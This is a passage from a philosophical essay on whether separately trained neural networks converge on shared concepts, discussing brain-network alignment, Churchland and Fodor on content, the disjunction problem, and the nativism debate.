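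These findings fit the Umwelt hypothesis, since a network without a body matches people least on bodily experience. They also fit Huh and colleagues' weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, which limits agreement to the information that two kinds of data share. The ratings measure human experience rather than the world in general, so a network could encode the chemistry of a rose's scent in detail and still be wrong about how strongly people associate roses with smell.

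### Do brains and networks agree?

A brain differs from an image network much more than two image networks differ from each other. It grows in a body with needs, and it probably doesn't learn by anything quite like gradient descent. If brains and networks still arrived at the same representations, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to similar design.

*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) reviews the evidence for vision. Researchers usually show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then try to predict the activity of the animal's neurons from the network's. Networks account for about half of the variation in high-level visual cortex, and this figure has hardly changed in ten years, although networks have become much better at recognising objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that among networks above about 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones predict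 these neurons less well. If better networks and brains were approaching the same representation, the more accurate networks should predict the neurons better.

Muzellec and Kar found that it is harder to predict a network's activity from a brain's than the other way around, so the networks seem to represent many things that the brain does not. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture were easier to predict from the brain. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks pick up many fragile cues that don't carry over to new situations. If so, some of the differences between networks and brains look like flaws in the networks, as in the Anna Karenina scenario.

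Chen and Bonner, however, found a small set of dimensions that brains share with networks of different architectures. Mineault thinks both results can be right. Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most, so it could find a few shared dimensions and miss many weaker ones that only the networks have. Comparisons between image networks and language models also found better agreement on the main directions than on the rest.

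The evidence from language models is mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support the Platonic hypothesis. Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another, models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

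A language model's success at predicting human brain activity can't show whether the model has learned about the world or about a human view of it, because the human view also comes from human brains. Other animals provide a better test. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which pictures of 92 objects produced related patterns of similarity in recordings from human brains and from macaque neurons. Macaques don't use human language, so language can't be the only source of the shared pattern. But their eyes and brains are much like ours, so the pattern could still be specific to primates.

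### Categories that serve many inquirers

Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about natural kinds, the categories that sort things well and not arbitrarily, such as chemical elements and biological species. Realists say that the world determines which categories are natural kinds. In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) objects that scientists choose categories partly to suit their own interests, and that realists can't explain why categories chosen this way should match the world's own.

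A network's successful predictions don't prove that its concepts match real divisions in the world. Franklin-Hall imagines one scientist who wants to explain every detail of every individual and another who cares only about the coarsest patterns. Both would use very different categories from ours, and each would succeed by their own standards.

But a category must do more than suit somebody's purposes to be a natural kind. Three ceiling fans and a particular geranium wouldn't be a natural kind even if all we wanted was to pick them out. Franklin-Hall therefore proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve us well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. Franklin-Hall calls these categories "categorical bottlenecks" because many different purposes lead to them, as liquid from all parts of a bottle passes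 through its neck.

Two facts about the world allow such categories to exist. First, properties tend to come in clusters, so people interested in different properties often end up with the same groups. Somebody who studies feathers and somebody who studies beaks will both pick out birds. Second, some things play a part in many different processes. Neurons help explain much of what both snails and seals do, so biologists with quite different questions all find the category useful.

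But even with clustering, an inquirer who cared only about tooth wear might group an animal with local animals of another species, because tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives. How many inquirers count as neighbours also depends on us, so natural kinds are only partly objective on this account.

Franklin-Hall was writing about scientists, but networks could also serve as the neighbouring inquirers. If networks with different senses and goals all grouped birds together, that would be evidence that BIRD picks out a bottleneck. DOORKNOB is a less promising candidate, since Fodor came to explain it by how things strike minds like ours. The networks that researchers usually compare may be too similar to us to show much either way.

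A better test would use data that nobody selected to suit people, such as recordings from ultraviolet cameras or echolocation devices that move without a human operator. Bosch and colleagues recommend studying other species and neglected senses such as smell for a similar reason. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, networks trained on sufficiently rich data of this kind should become more like today's networks as they improve. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, they should form separate clusters according to their senses and goals, even when they are large and capable. On Franklin-Hall's account, the result should vary by category, and the most widely useful categories should appear in most of the clusters.

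The most informative comparisons would be between networks that have the same information but use it for different goals, because missing information couldn't then explain any disagreement. Xie and colleagues' experiment with computer-generated pictures comes close to this, and suggests that different goals can lead to the same categories. But people had designed the objects in those pictures, so even though the networks had different goals, they still saw only what people had selected.

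## Does a shared similarity structure amount to a shared concept?

The last premise of the convergence argument is that the networks share concepts. Concepts in Fodor's strict sense have content and combine to form thoughts, and a similarity score measures neither of these. Without further argument, a high score doesn't show that two networks represent the same things in the philosophical sense. Philosophers debated this inference in the 1990s, when the networks they discussed had only a handful of neurons.

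### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a network's activation space, whose coordinates are the activities of the neurons in a layer. On this view, two concepts are similar in content if they lie close together. Laakso and Cottrell point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) that this fits psychological findings that people largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

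Churchland illustrated the idea with a space for faces, simplified to three dimensions. Each dimension stands for a property that affects how alike faces look, such as nose width.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that distances in such a space mean nothing until we know what the dimensions stand for. If one dimension stood for the person's weight instead of the width of their nose, the distances would no longer predict which faces look alike. To compare my space with yours, we must first establish that our dimensions mean the same thing. But Churchland had hoped to replace the notion of sameness of meaning with similarity.

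Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, added the case of two people who think about Nebraska. One believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and Churchland's theory provides no way to determine how much this difference affects whether their concepts of Nebraska are similar.

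They also asked where the dimensions get their own content. Churchland's answer, as they understood it, was that a dimension stands for redness because red things cause activity along it. They replied that if RED can get its content from red things, DOG could get its content from dogs, without needing a position in the space.

### The colour-naming experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tried to meet the 1992 objection by comparing distances instead of dimensions. For each network, they calculated the distance between every two items, then correlated the two networks' lists of distances. Like later measures of similarity structure, this works regardless of what the neurons stand for or how many there are. They proposed that two points represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space.

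Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of its light at wavelengths across the visible spectrum. The networks received the samples in four codes, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sensory systems of different species. One code used decimal numbers, another used binary digits, and a third spread each measurement over five input units. The fourth left out the light measurements and gave each sample only its number in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so the number still carried some information about colour.

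The first experiment used five networks with three hidden neurons for each code. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks trained on the same code and above 0.8 between networks trained on different codes for the light. Correlations between the light-code networks and the list-number networks were somewhat lower.

In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used only the decimal code and the list numbers, and varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. Among those that learned it, the distances in the hidden layer had an average correlation of 0.934 between networks of different sizes for each code. The networks had not simply copied their inputs, since the correlation between hidden-layer distances and input distances averaged only 0.232 for the decimal code and 0.333 for the list numbers.

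Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had a robust criterion of similar content. However, some of the agreement between codes existed before training. Two of the three codes for light had almost identical patterns of distances, and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which would tend to separate the samples into the same five groups whatever the code. The list numbers were the hardest test, and in the second experiment the correlation between list-number networks and light networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

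### What are the points about?

Churchland called the result a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a semantic space stand for properties, such as the width of a nose, while each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare neural spaces, which answers the question of how two brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states. Fodor and Lepore compared this question to asking how a wooden object and a plastic one can both be pawns, which is reasonable to ask but has nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland still needed an argument that states with similar patterns of activity have similar content.

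The list-number networks, for example, never received any information about light, so the points in their hidden layers might stand for colours or for stretches of a list. Their correlation with the light networks would be the same in either case.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell. Suppose my concept of a rock depends only on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. You agree with me on all three, but your space also has a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. My space fits inside yours, yet we seem to have different concepts of a rock. This counts against Churchland's suggestion that two people share concepts if one person's space fits inside the other's. But Laakso and Cottrell compared distances in the whole space, and your belief would change the distance between rocks and turtles.

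Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similar content would be enough, even if somebody could measure the similarity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is much like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without, but the tiger makes it far more dangerous. Concepts also have to combine. "Brown dog" and "brown cat" get their meanings from their parts because "brown" means the same in both, and meanings that are merely similar may not stay similar when combined with others.

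They expected Churchland to reply that a radically new theory need not do everything the old one did. But if sharing a concept requires identical content, the evidence from pictures and text is far from enough to show that image networks and language models share concepts, because they match mainly in their broad groupings.

### The disjunction problem

The Platonic representation hypothesis has revived the dispute. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren base their objection on Fodor's disjunction problem, which arises for the natural-seeming view that a state means whatever causes it. If dogs cause a state and a horse in poor light causes it too, we want to say that the state means *dog* and that the horse has caused a mistake. But on this view the state means *dog or horse in poor light*, so it is correct both times, and nobody could ever misrepresent anything.

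A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes a state in the brain. The dog, the light and the image are all causes of that state, so a theory must also explain why the state is about the dog and not the light or the image.

Landau and Keren argue that alignment scores can't solve this problem, because they measure only how each network's responses to different items are related. Suppose two networks respond identically to every dog and every badly lit horse. They will get a perfect score whether both networks' states mean *dog*, both mean *dog or horse in poor light*, or the two differ in meaning. Making the same mistakes would even raise their score.

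Neuroscientists have a similar problem in practice. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Some researchers concluded that it specialises in faces. Others found that it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers, and proposed that it handles whatever a person is expert at recognising. Nearly everybody is expert at recognising faces, so the region's response to faces fits both descriptions. Researchers can separate properties that usually go together by varying them independently, but only if they have thought of those properties.

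Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can score higher by chance. Landau and Keren see this as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, but the two problems are different. A statistical correction can remove chance agreement, while the disjunction problem would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly and for good reason.

### Content from causes

Fodor's own solution distinguishes between the causes. Badly lit horses cause the DOG state only because dogs cause it and the horses look like dogs. If dogs no longer caused it, the horses wouldn't either, but if the horses no longer caused it, dogs still would. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence, and on his account it is why the state means *dog*. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) compares this solution with Fred Dretske's, which relies on the function of a state, and concludes that neither achieves what its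 author hoped.

To apply Fodor's theory to a network, researchers would have to find out which of its responses depend on which others. A similarity score doesn't show this, because it covers only responses to the items they presented. Experiments that alter the items are more useful, such as Athanasiadis and colleagues' test of whether two networks depend on the same cues.

Language models are a difficult case for a causal theory. Dogs affect a language model only through what people write, so its response to dogs depends on its response to words like "dog". If people had always called horses "dogs", the same state would presumably have been linked to horses. On a simple reading of asymmetric dependence, the state would be about the word and not the animal. The same reasoning might imply that an image network's states are about patterns of pixels. A causal theorist who says that both networks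 have the concept DOG therefore has to explain how their states can be about something beyond their data.

### Content from functions

Ruth Millikan and others hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, if a state was useful to a creature's ancestors because it occurred when dogs were present, it means *dog*, and a horse that triggers it causes an error.

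Networks have no ancestors in this sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a related difficulty with the story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. Swampman behaves like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory its states would have no content. The same would be true of a network whose weights came from a random-number generator and happened to match those of a trained network.

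Nicholas Shea holds that learning can provide functions too. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) developed Churchland's approach into a theory of content for trained networks, in which content depends partly on a network's inputs and outputs and partly on the circumstances in which its representations arose. In later work, as Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but holds that it could acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from its successes and failures.

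Poldrack uses a network's training to answer the disjunction problem. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, can make an image network classify it as a gibbon. The problem is that the network's "gibbon" state could be taken to mean *gibbon or altered panda*, in which case the network has made no mistake. Poldrack replies that we know the network was trained to reduce errors in classifying pictures of objects, and by that standard calling a panda a gibbon is an error.

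This works well when the training examples separate the possible meanings, but they may not. If every 0 in the training set is red, the objective doesn't determine whether a blue 0 should count. Similarly, a language model's states might have the function of tracking words, or of tracking dogs because that helps predict words. Poldrack acknowledges that this approach may not extend to more abstract concepts.

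If functions determine content, two networks with the same similarity structure could represent different things because they learned different tasks. On this view, content also depends on how the rest of the network uses a state. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and kept their connections to one another, their activity might no longer make the animal flee. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a network's representations do in particular tasks.

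Experiments that put one network's representation into another are better evidence of a shared concept than similarity scores are. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a language model could often use another model's representation of France to answer a question about capitals. But such experiments are not conclusive, because Smith and colleagues got an image network to sort clusters of noise into classes, even though the noise had no earlier function that the network could have shared.

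### Do networks represent anything at all?

Some philosophers doubt that talk of representations in brains or networks is more than a convenient description. Poldrack defends realism about representations, the view that they exist and help explain behaviour.

Poldrack accepts that a state doesn't represent something just because that thing reliably causes it. Cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar, but few philosophers would say that they represent it the way thoughts represent things. The states of image networks and of the visual brain are also organised in a way that reflects the structure of the visual world, in which objects have parts and the parts have edges, and this organisation explains how the system recognises objects. Representations in brains can also guide behaviour when the thing they represent is absent. By stimulating neurons directly, researchers have made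 a mouse behave as if it saw something that wasn't there. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is a rough parallel in language models, since the model that answered "Paris" had not read the word "France".

Poldrack also argues that anything that behaves intelligently must have representations of this kind. If each pixel can be one of 256 shades of grey, two pixels have more than 65,000 possible combinations. The number of possible photographs is far too large for any system to store the right response to each. A system can respond sensibly to new pictures only if its internal organisation matches regularities in the world, such as the fact that an object remains the same when it moves slightly.

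This is a good reason to think that converged networks share more than a convenient description. But a network could have representations that lack the precise content of human concepts and are not parts of thoughts. Shea says that the 2003 theory does not extend to conceptual representation and does not imply that networks can fully combine their representations the way thoughts combine concepts. A shared representation may therefore have content and still not be a shared concept in Fodor's sense.

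### Content from resemblance

A third kind of theory is more favourable to the convergence argument. Townsend (2023), who extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test several such theories, describes their central idea as a correspondence between how representations relate to each other and how the things they represent are organised. For example, places that are close together on a map are close together on the ground. If this kind of resemblance determines content, two networks with the same similarity structure should represent the same things.

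One difficulty is that a simple pattern of similarities can fit many things. Five evenly spaced points in a row could stand for weights, dates or musical notes. Richer patterns fit fewer things, and Ramidi and Scharp describe experiments that show how much this helps with matching. In one, a program was given the pictures that went with a small set of words, and had to match two new words to two new pictures using only their similarities to the given ones. It was right about 80% of the time when given 21 words and about 90% when given 83, compared with 50% by chance. In another, researchers matched image and language networks without any paired examples, and used the match to sort small photographs into ten classes. They sorted 51.1% correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

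However, in both experiments the researchers had already chosen the set of candidate words and pictures. The patterns helped find the best match among these candidates, but this doesn't show that a pattern is about whatever it matches best. For example, a crack in a wall may happen to follow the course of the Danube without being a map of the river.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest combining resemblance with causes to explain meaning. People experience mountains and trails together, so they write about them together, and language models then represent the two words as similar. In their view, a representation gets its meaning from its place in this whole process. This view can account for words like "dragon", which has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, such as the words for serpents and monsters. A theory that relies only on causes has more trouble with "dragon", because there are no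 dragons to cause people's thoughts about them.

Ramidi and Scharp apply this idea to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but has never seen anything they write about. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand instructions for building a coconut catapult. Ramidi and Scharp reply that if it had a camera, it could match the pattern of similarities among its pictures to the pattern among the islanders' words. It might then work out what "coconut" refers to without having seen a coconut. This is a plausible way to learn what a word means, but it depends on the camera, which gives the octopus a causal connection to the world that the messages alone did not provide.

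### The same concept with different neighbours

If Fodor is right about content, two minds can also share a concept without sharing any similarity structure. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe his view as the claim that content consists only of causal or lawful relations to the world. A vet might think of dogs as similar to cats and rabbits, while someone afraid of dogs thinks of them as similar to wolves and snakes. On Fodor's view, both have the concept DOG if each has a mental representation with the right causal or lawful relation to dogs. The two people who disagree about Nebraska share a concept for the same reason.

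When Koepke and colleagues searched millions of items, they found that an item's nearest neighbours in an image network were hardly ever its nearest neighbours in a language model. Churchland would have to count this as a difference in content, but Fodor could say that it shows only which items each network represents as similar, and not that the networks have different concepts.

Similarity structure has some relevance even on Fodor's theory. If a network represents gulls and sparrows identically, it has no state that responds to gulls but not to sparrows, so it can't have the concept GULL. But once a network distinguishes gulls from everything else, whether it represents them as more similar to sparrows or to waves makes no difference on this theory.

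## Would convergence refute the nativist?

Even if separately trained networks came to share concepts because of their data, it wouldn't follow that people learn their concepts. Nativism is a claim about how humans get concepts, and a network can show only how a learner might get them. Nativists can also say that they expected learners to end up with the same concepts, or that networks have an innate endowment too.

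### The case for empiricism

A network's random starting weights contain nothing about dogs or birds. If even one network learns to group dogs together and separate them from birds, then a learner can do this without anything innate that is specific to dogs or birds. Convergence also shows that the success did not depend on a lucky start. This helps the empiricist, who has to explain why nearly everybody ends up with the concept DOG.

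Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, argues that the achievements of deep learning make it substantially more plausible that people and many animals think rationally without innate theories or concepts. Buckner does not claim that the mind starts out blank. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist, describes cognition as a function of algorithms, formats for representing information, innate knowledge and experience. In his view, an empiricist sets the formats and the innate knowledge to zero, allows a minimal algorithm, and leaves the rest to experience. Buckner replies that Locke and Hume allowed the mind much more than this, and that most deep-learning research does too.

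Buckner would like to turn the dispute into an experiment. Engineers could program abstract knowledge into some systems, give others only general abilities to learn it, and see which were more successful or more like people. Agreement between two networks would matter less in this experiment than their resemblance to people. *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (2023) follows the debate from behaviourism to deep learning and concludes that deep learning does not strongly encourage empiricism.

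### Why nativists also expect agreement

Other nativists besides Chomsky also use agreement between people as evidence. In *The building blocks of thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) give seven arguments for concept nativism, including an argument from universality. Samuels explains in *Nativism* that many linguists think the properties shared by all possible human languages are evidence for an innate language faculty.

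When learners form the same concepts, the likelier explanation is whatever they had in common. That is their innate endowment if they shared it but had different experiences, and their experience if they shared that but had different endowments.

Blind people have a similar endowment to sighted people but different experience. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, describe an experiment in which people blind since infancy heard piano chords from different directions. Part of their visual cortex was more active when they judged where a sound came from than when they judged which chord it was. The same happened when they judged which finger an experimenter had touched. In sighted people, this area helps to represent where visible things are, so it had apparently kept its function although its input now came from the ears and skin. Laurence and Margolis conclude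 that experience can change the brain only within innate limits.

However, people's experiences are never completely different. Blind and sighted people both have to find their way among solid objects, which could account for some of what their brains have in common. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism* notes that a feature might occur in every language because it is useful, or because of how languages developed historically. Innate abilities can also disappear. Infants learning English can tell apart two Hindi consonants that sound the same to English-speaking adults. We therefore can't tell whether a trait is innate just from whether all adults share it.

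Researchers most often vary a network's random seed, but this doesn't test nativism, because nativists and empiricists should both expect networks that differ only in seed to agree. If engineers built the concept DOG into a network's design, for example, every copy would have it, whatever its seed. Comparing architectures is more useful, but researchers have mostly compared designs that all lack built-in concepts. A more direct test would give some networks built-in knowledge of objects, withhold it from others, and train both groups on the same data. If they ended up alike, the built-in knowledge would seem unnecessary, at least for a learner with that much data.

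### Do networks have a nativist's endowment?

A nativist could also attribute the networks' agreement to their shared architecture, objective and learning rule, all of which can affect what a network represents. The theorems that derive a single representation from the data also make assumptions about the learner. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) reports that some people think language models vindicate rationalism, the philosophical tradition nativism belongs to, because the models would not work without built-in biases. It argues that whether they do depends on which kind of empiricism one has in mind.

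Empiricists have always needed some innate structure, because nothing can learn from experience without it. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even a behaviourist is "up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, therefore locate the disagreement in the "acquisition base", the psychological structures that a learner uses to acquire everything else and did not get by learning or any other psychological process. Empiricists think that this base contains a few general-purpose systems, while nativists think it also contains many specialised ones, such as systems for faces, numbers or language. There are many possible positions in between.

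On this view, nativists can accept that people learn a great deal. An innate system for recognising faces would still have to learn each new face. A nativist need not even believe in innate concepts. *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (Margolis and Laurence, 2024) discusses the theory that babies begin with abstract representations of things like objects and agents. Some philosophers would say that these representations combine too inflexibly to count as concepts, but Margolis and Laurence think a learner that starts with them has a nativist acquisition base either way.

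Long (2024) makes the same distinction for machines in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*. A nativist system starts with features specific to some domain, while an empiricist system starts with only general ones. So whether a network's endowment supports nativism depends on how specialised its biases are.

| Built-in feature | What it does | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
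| Stochastic gradient descent | Leads the network to some solutions rather than others that give the same answers | Empiricism, because the same rule works for pictures, text and arithmetic |
| Preference for small weights or simple solutions | Rules out many convoluted ways of fitting the data | Empiricism, for the same reason |
| Transformer architecture | Lets each part of the input affect how the network processes the others | Empiricism, because engineers use it for many kinds of data |
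| Convolution, common in image networks | Looks for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture | Mostly empiricism, since it suits pictures but includes nothing about particular kinds of thing |
| Rule for choosing which inputs are views of the same thing | Determines which differences the network learns to ignore | Either, depending on the rule |

The last row is the most interesting for a nativist. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, somebody had to know which captions described the same photograph. A child could instead use a general-purpose rule, such as treating what she sees from one moment to the next as the same thing. But she might also have a built-in system that follows an object as it moves and passes out of sight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Susan Carey thinks infants have such a system, and that it uses an innate concept of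 an object as something that continues to exist when nobody perceives it. If networks could learn human-like categories only with the help of a built-in object tracker, their success would support Carey's view.

Most of the biases known to affect convergence are general enough for an empiricist to accept, so nativists can't defend their view just by pointing out that networks have built-in biases. They have to show that networks also have something specialised built in, or that people need something specialised even if networks don't.

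### More experience than a child gets

Networks often learn from far more data than people do, so nativists have good reason to think that people might need more innate structure. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, a learner's experience contains too little information for general-purpose learning to explain what the learner acquires. This is compatible with people generalising beyond their experience, which any learner has to do.

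Margolis and Laurence give the example of squirrels that the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised away from other squirrels and without solid objects to handle. When the squirrels eventually got nuts, they went through the usual motions of digging a hole and burying the nuts, even on a solid floor. They could not have learned these motions from other squirrels or from practice.

They also give an example from language. Some English-speaking children go through a stage of asking questions like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?", though the adults around them don't talk like that. The children repeat a single word such as "what" or "who" but not a phrase such as "which Smurf". German allows such repetition and has the same restriction. Margolis and Laurence think the children are following an innate constraint on possible grammars, since English doesn't provide the pattern.

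Long points out that such arguments don't show that AI needs innate knowledge, because AI systems often have much more data than people. But for the same reason, a network that has learned to recognise dogs from an enormous number of photographs doesn't show that a toddler could learn DOG from meeting a few dogs. The difference isn't always so large. López-Cardona and colleagues reported that some language models trained on far less text than usual matched human brain activity almost as well as the rest. This suggests that some human-like structure doesn't require billions of words, though matching brain activity is not the same as acquiring a particular concept.

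A nativist can also compare training a network to the evolution of a species rather than to childhood. Evolution had a very long time to adapt animals to regular features of the world, such as solid objects and predators. If many different learners would represent objects similarly after enough experience, natural selection might have built the same representation into animals. Convergence would then help explain why we have innate concepts of such things, rather than showing that we lack them. This argument doesn't work for CARBURETOR, because carburetors are too recent for us to have evolved a concept of them.

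Networks that learn from text have another advantage. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) describes language as a store of abstractions developed over many generations. It argues that a sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, can recover much of the conceptual structure behind human thought by learning a language. This suggests how a child could acquire many concepts without being born with them. It doesn't explain how the people who developed the language got those concepts, and a nativist could say that some were innate.

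### Why do doorknobs give us DOORKNOB?

Fodor could instead have replied that triggering also predicts agreement. If people share a built-in process that produces DOORKNOB, and doorknobs set it off, everyone who encounters doorknobs will get the same concept.

But this reply has to explain why doorknobs are what trigger the concept DOORKNOB, a problem that came to worry Fodor. A person who learns the concept from evidence needs to see doorknobs because, as Margolis and Laurence put it, doorknobs provide information about doorknobs and none about giraffes. A trigger need not be related to its effect in this way, so our brains might have been built to acquire DOORKNOB from seeing a giraffe.

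His answer is that being a doorknob depends on how things strike minds like ours, much as being funny depends on what amuses people. If being funny just is being apt to amuse people, it's no coincidence that funny jokes amuse people. In the same way, if being a doorknob depends on the effect that doorknobs have on us, it's no coincidence that they have it.

If being a doorknob depends on our minds, it is harder to explain why a learner with a very different mind would also group doorknobs together. A network that does so may resemble us in the relevant way. But doorknobs may also have something in common that a learner can discover from the data, even if its mind is unlike ours. In that case, we could explain why people acquire DOORKNOB from doorknobs without saying that being a doorknob depends on our minds.

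The networks researchers usually study can't settle this, because people selected and labelled their photographs. Even unselected, unlabelled photographs would contain a human contribution if they showed objects such as doorknobs, which people design to fit human hands. Birds would be a better test of the general idea, because they share ancestry and anatomy whatever anybody thinks of them. If very different learners agreed about birds, their agreement would be easier to explain by features of the birds than by features of the learners.

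### Innate attractors

In Fodor's 2008 account, a person first learns a stereotype, and then a brain process that psychology can't describe takes her from the stereotype to the concept.

He compared the second stage to falling into an attractor, a state that a system tends towards once it gets close enough. The process is like a ball on a surface with several hollows, each representing a concept. Experience determines where the ball starts, and it then rolls into a nearby hollow. Our biology determines where the hollows are, so two people with slightly different experiences of doorknobs can end up with the same concept. On this account, the routes to a concept are innate, though the concept itself need not be present at birth.

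Fodor could accept most of the evidence for convergence, because it mainly concerns the first stage. A network that represents robins as closer to canaries than to salmon has learned something much like a stereotype, and he agreed that people learn those. He would say the evidence doesn't address the step from a stereotype to a concept.

The claim that the attractors are innate is easier to challenge. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea points out that training often creates attractors or clusters in a network's activation space. Their positions therefore don't have to be innate. If networks with different architectures developed the same attractors from the same data, that would be evidence that experience can determine those positions. But so far, the best evidence for agreement between very different networks concerns broad groupings. Innate attractors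 might still be needed to explain why people agree on finer distinctions.

Margolis and Laurence have two objections that don't depend on networks. First, Fodor's argument against learning concepts should also apply to stereotypes. If all learning requires testing hypotheses, a learner would already need to have the stereotype to test the right hypothesis. If she can learn a stereotype in some other way, perhaps she can learn a concept that way too.

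Second, people with the same stereotype can acquire different concepts. People in different cultures largely agree on the best examples of basic colours but draw colour boundaries in different places, and children pick up the local boundaries as they learn their language. Biology can't explain how they get from the same stereotype to different concepts. Fodor would need a process that responds to how other people use words, and Margolis and Laurence think such a process would have to be psychological.

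### Learning a primitive concept

If a person can learn a primitive concept without testing a hypothesis about it, she doesn't need to have had the concept all along. Margolis and Laurence explain how somebody could learn ZEBRA this way. She sees some zebras, notices their shape and stripes, and links these features to a new mental symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that causes their appearance. Seeing a zebra will then activate the symbol. A horse with painted stripes may activate it too, but when she learns about the paint, she will decide that the horse isn't a zebra.

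Fodor's own theory of content implies that this symbol means *zebra*, since painted horses activate it only because zebras do. Yet the learner never tested a hypothesis about what ZEBRA applies to. If she had met giraffes instead, the same process would have given her GIRAFFE. Margolis and Laurence think it plausible that evolution gave us the tendency to assume hidden natures. Their account therefore fits well with nativism, though it rejects Fodor's claim that ZEBRA itself can't be learned.

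Shea goes further, arguing that a new representation need not develop from existing ones. A network's distributed representations consist of the activity of many units, and Fodor had asked what they are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, he thought, the theory only describes how a brain implements a mind. If they are distributed over simpler representations, it repeats the old idea that we build new concepts from ones we already have.

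Shea replies that a unit may instead carry information without representing anything. In this sense, one thing carries information about another if it changes the other's probability, as the colour of a fruit changes the probability that it is ripe. One of Laakso and Cottrell's colour-naming networks shows how little a single unit may represent. It had 96 input units because it received twelve measurements of light, each written as eight binary digits. Each unit held one digit, which had no meaning without the other seven.

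Training can turn such information into a representation. NETtalk, a network from 1987, was trained only to produce the right pronunciation of written English, but its hidden layer came to separate vowels from consonants, which it had not done before training. Shea argues that by Fodor's own theory of content, among others, the network had acquired new representations. We can explain this by how the learning rule responded to correlations between units, without saying that the network inferred anything from what it already represented.

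Fodor might object that training is a brute-causal process, like a blow to the head. But a blow to the head would produce a useful concept only by extraordinary luck, whereas training depends systematically on the information in the data. If we change which letters go with which sounds, a network like NETtalk will learn something different. Convergence fits this account well, because networks that receive the same correlations may develop the same representations even if they started with none. Shea accepts Fodor's point that we can't explain the development of many representations by their content, but Fodor was wrong to infer that they must be innate.

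### Everything expressible, but not everything learned

Rule and Piantadosi accept something close to Fodor's claim about expressive power, but deny that it makes learning impossible. Given unlimited time and memory, a computer can carry out any computation using a few simple operations. If the mind starts with operations of this kind, it can in principle already express any concept that a computation can define. Learning then can't increase the mind's expressive power, but learning a concept doesn't require such an increase.

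In practice, people have limited time and memory, so learning can change what they are able to think. Rule and Piantadosi describe a model of how children learn words. The model starts with concepts such as CAUSE, GO and UP, and it can combine them to define LIFT: x lifts y when x causes y to go up. A learner who stores this combination as a unit can use it in longer thoughts without rebuilding it each time. She could express the idea before she stored it, but perhaps not as part of such a complicated thought.

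They reject two other assumptions behind Fodor's radical nativism. They think most lexical concepts have internal structure, perhaps made of parts that are not themselves concepts, and so need not be primitive. And they think possessing a concept is a matter of degree. Their example is *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which competitors vault across a canal on a long pole. A person who has just read this description has some grasp of the concept, though much less than a competitor.

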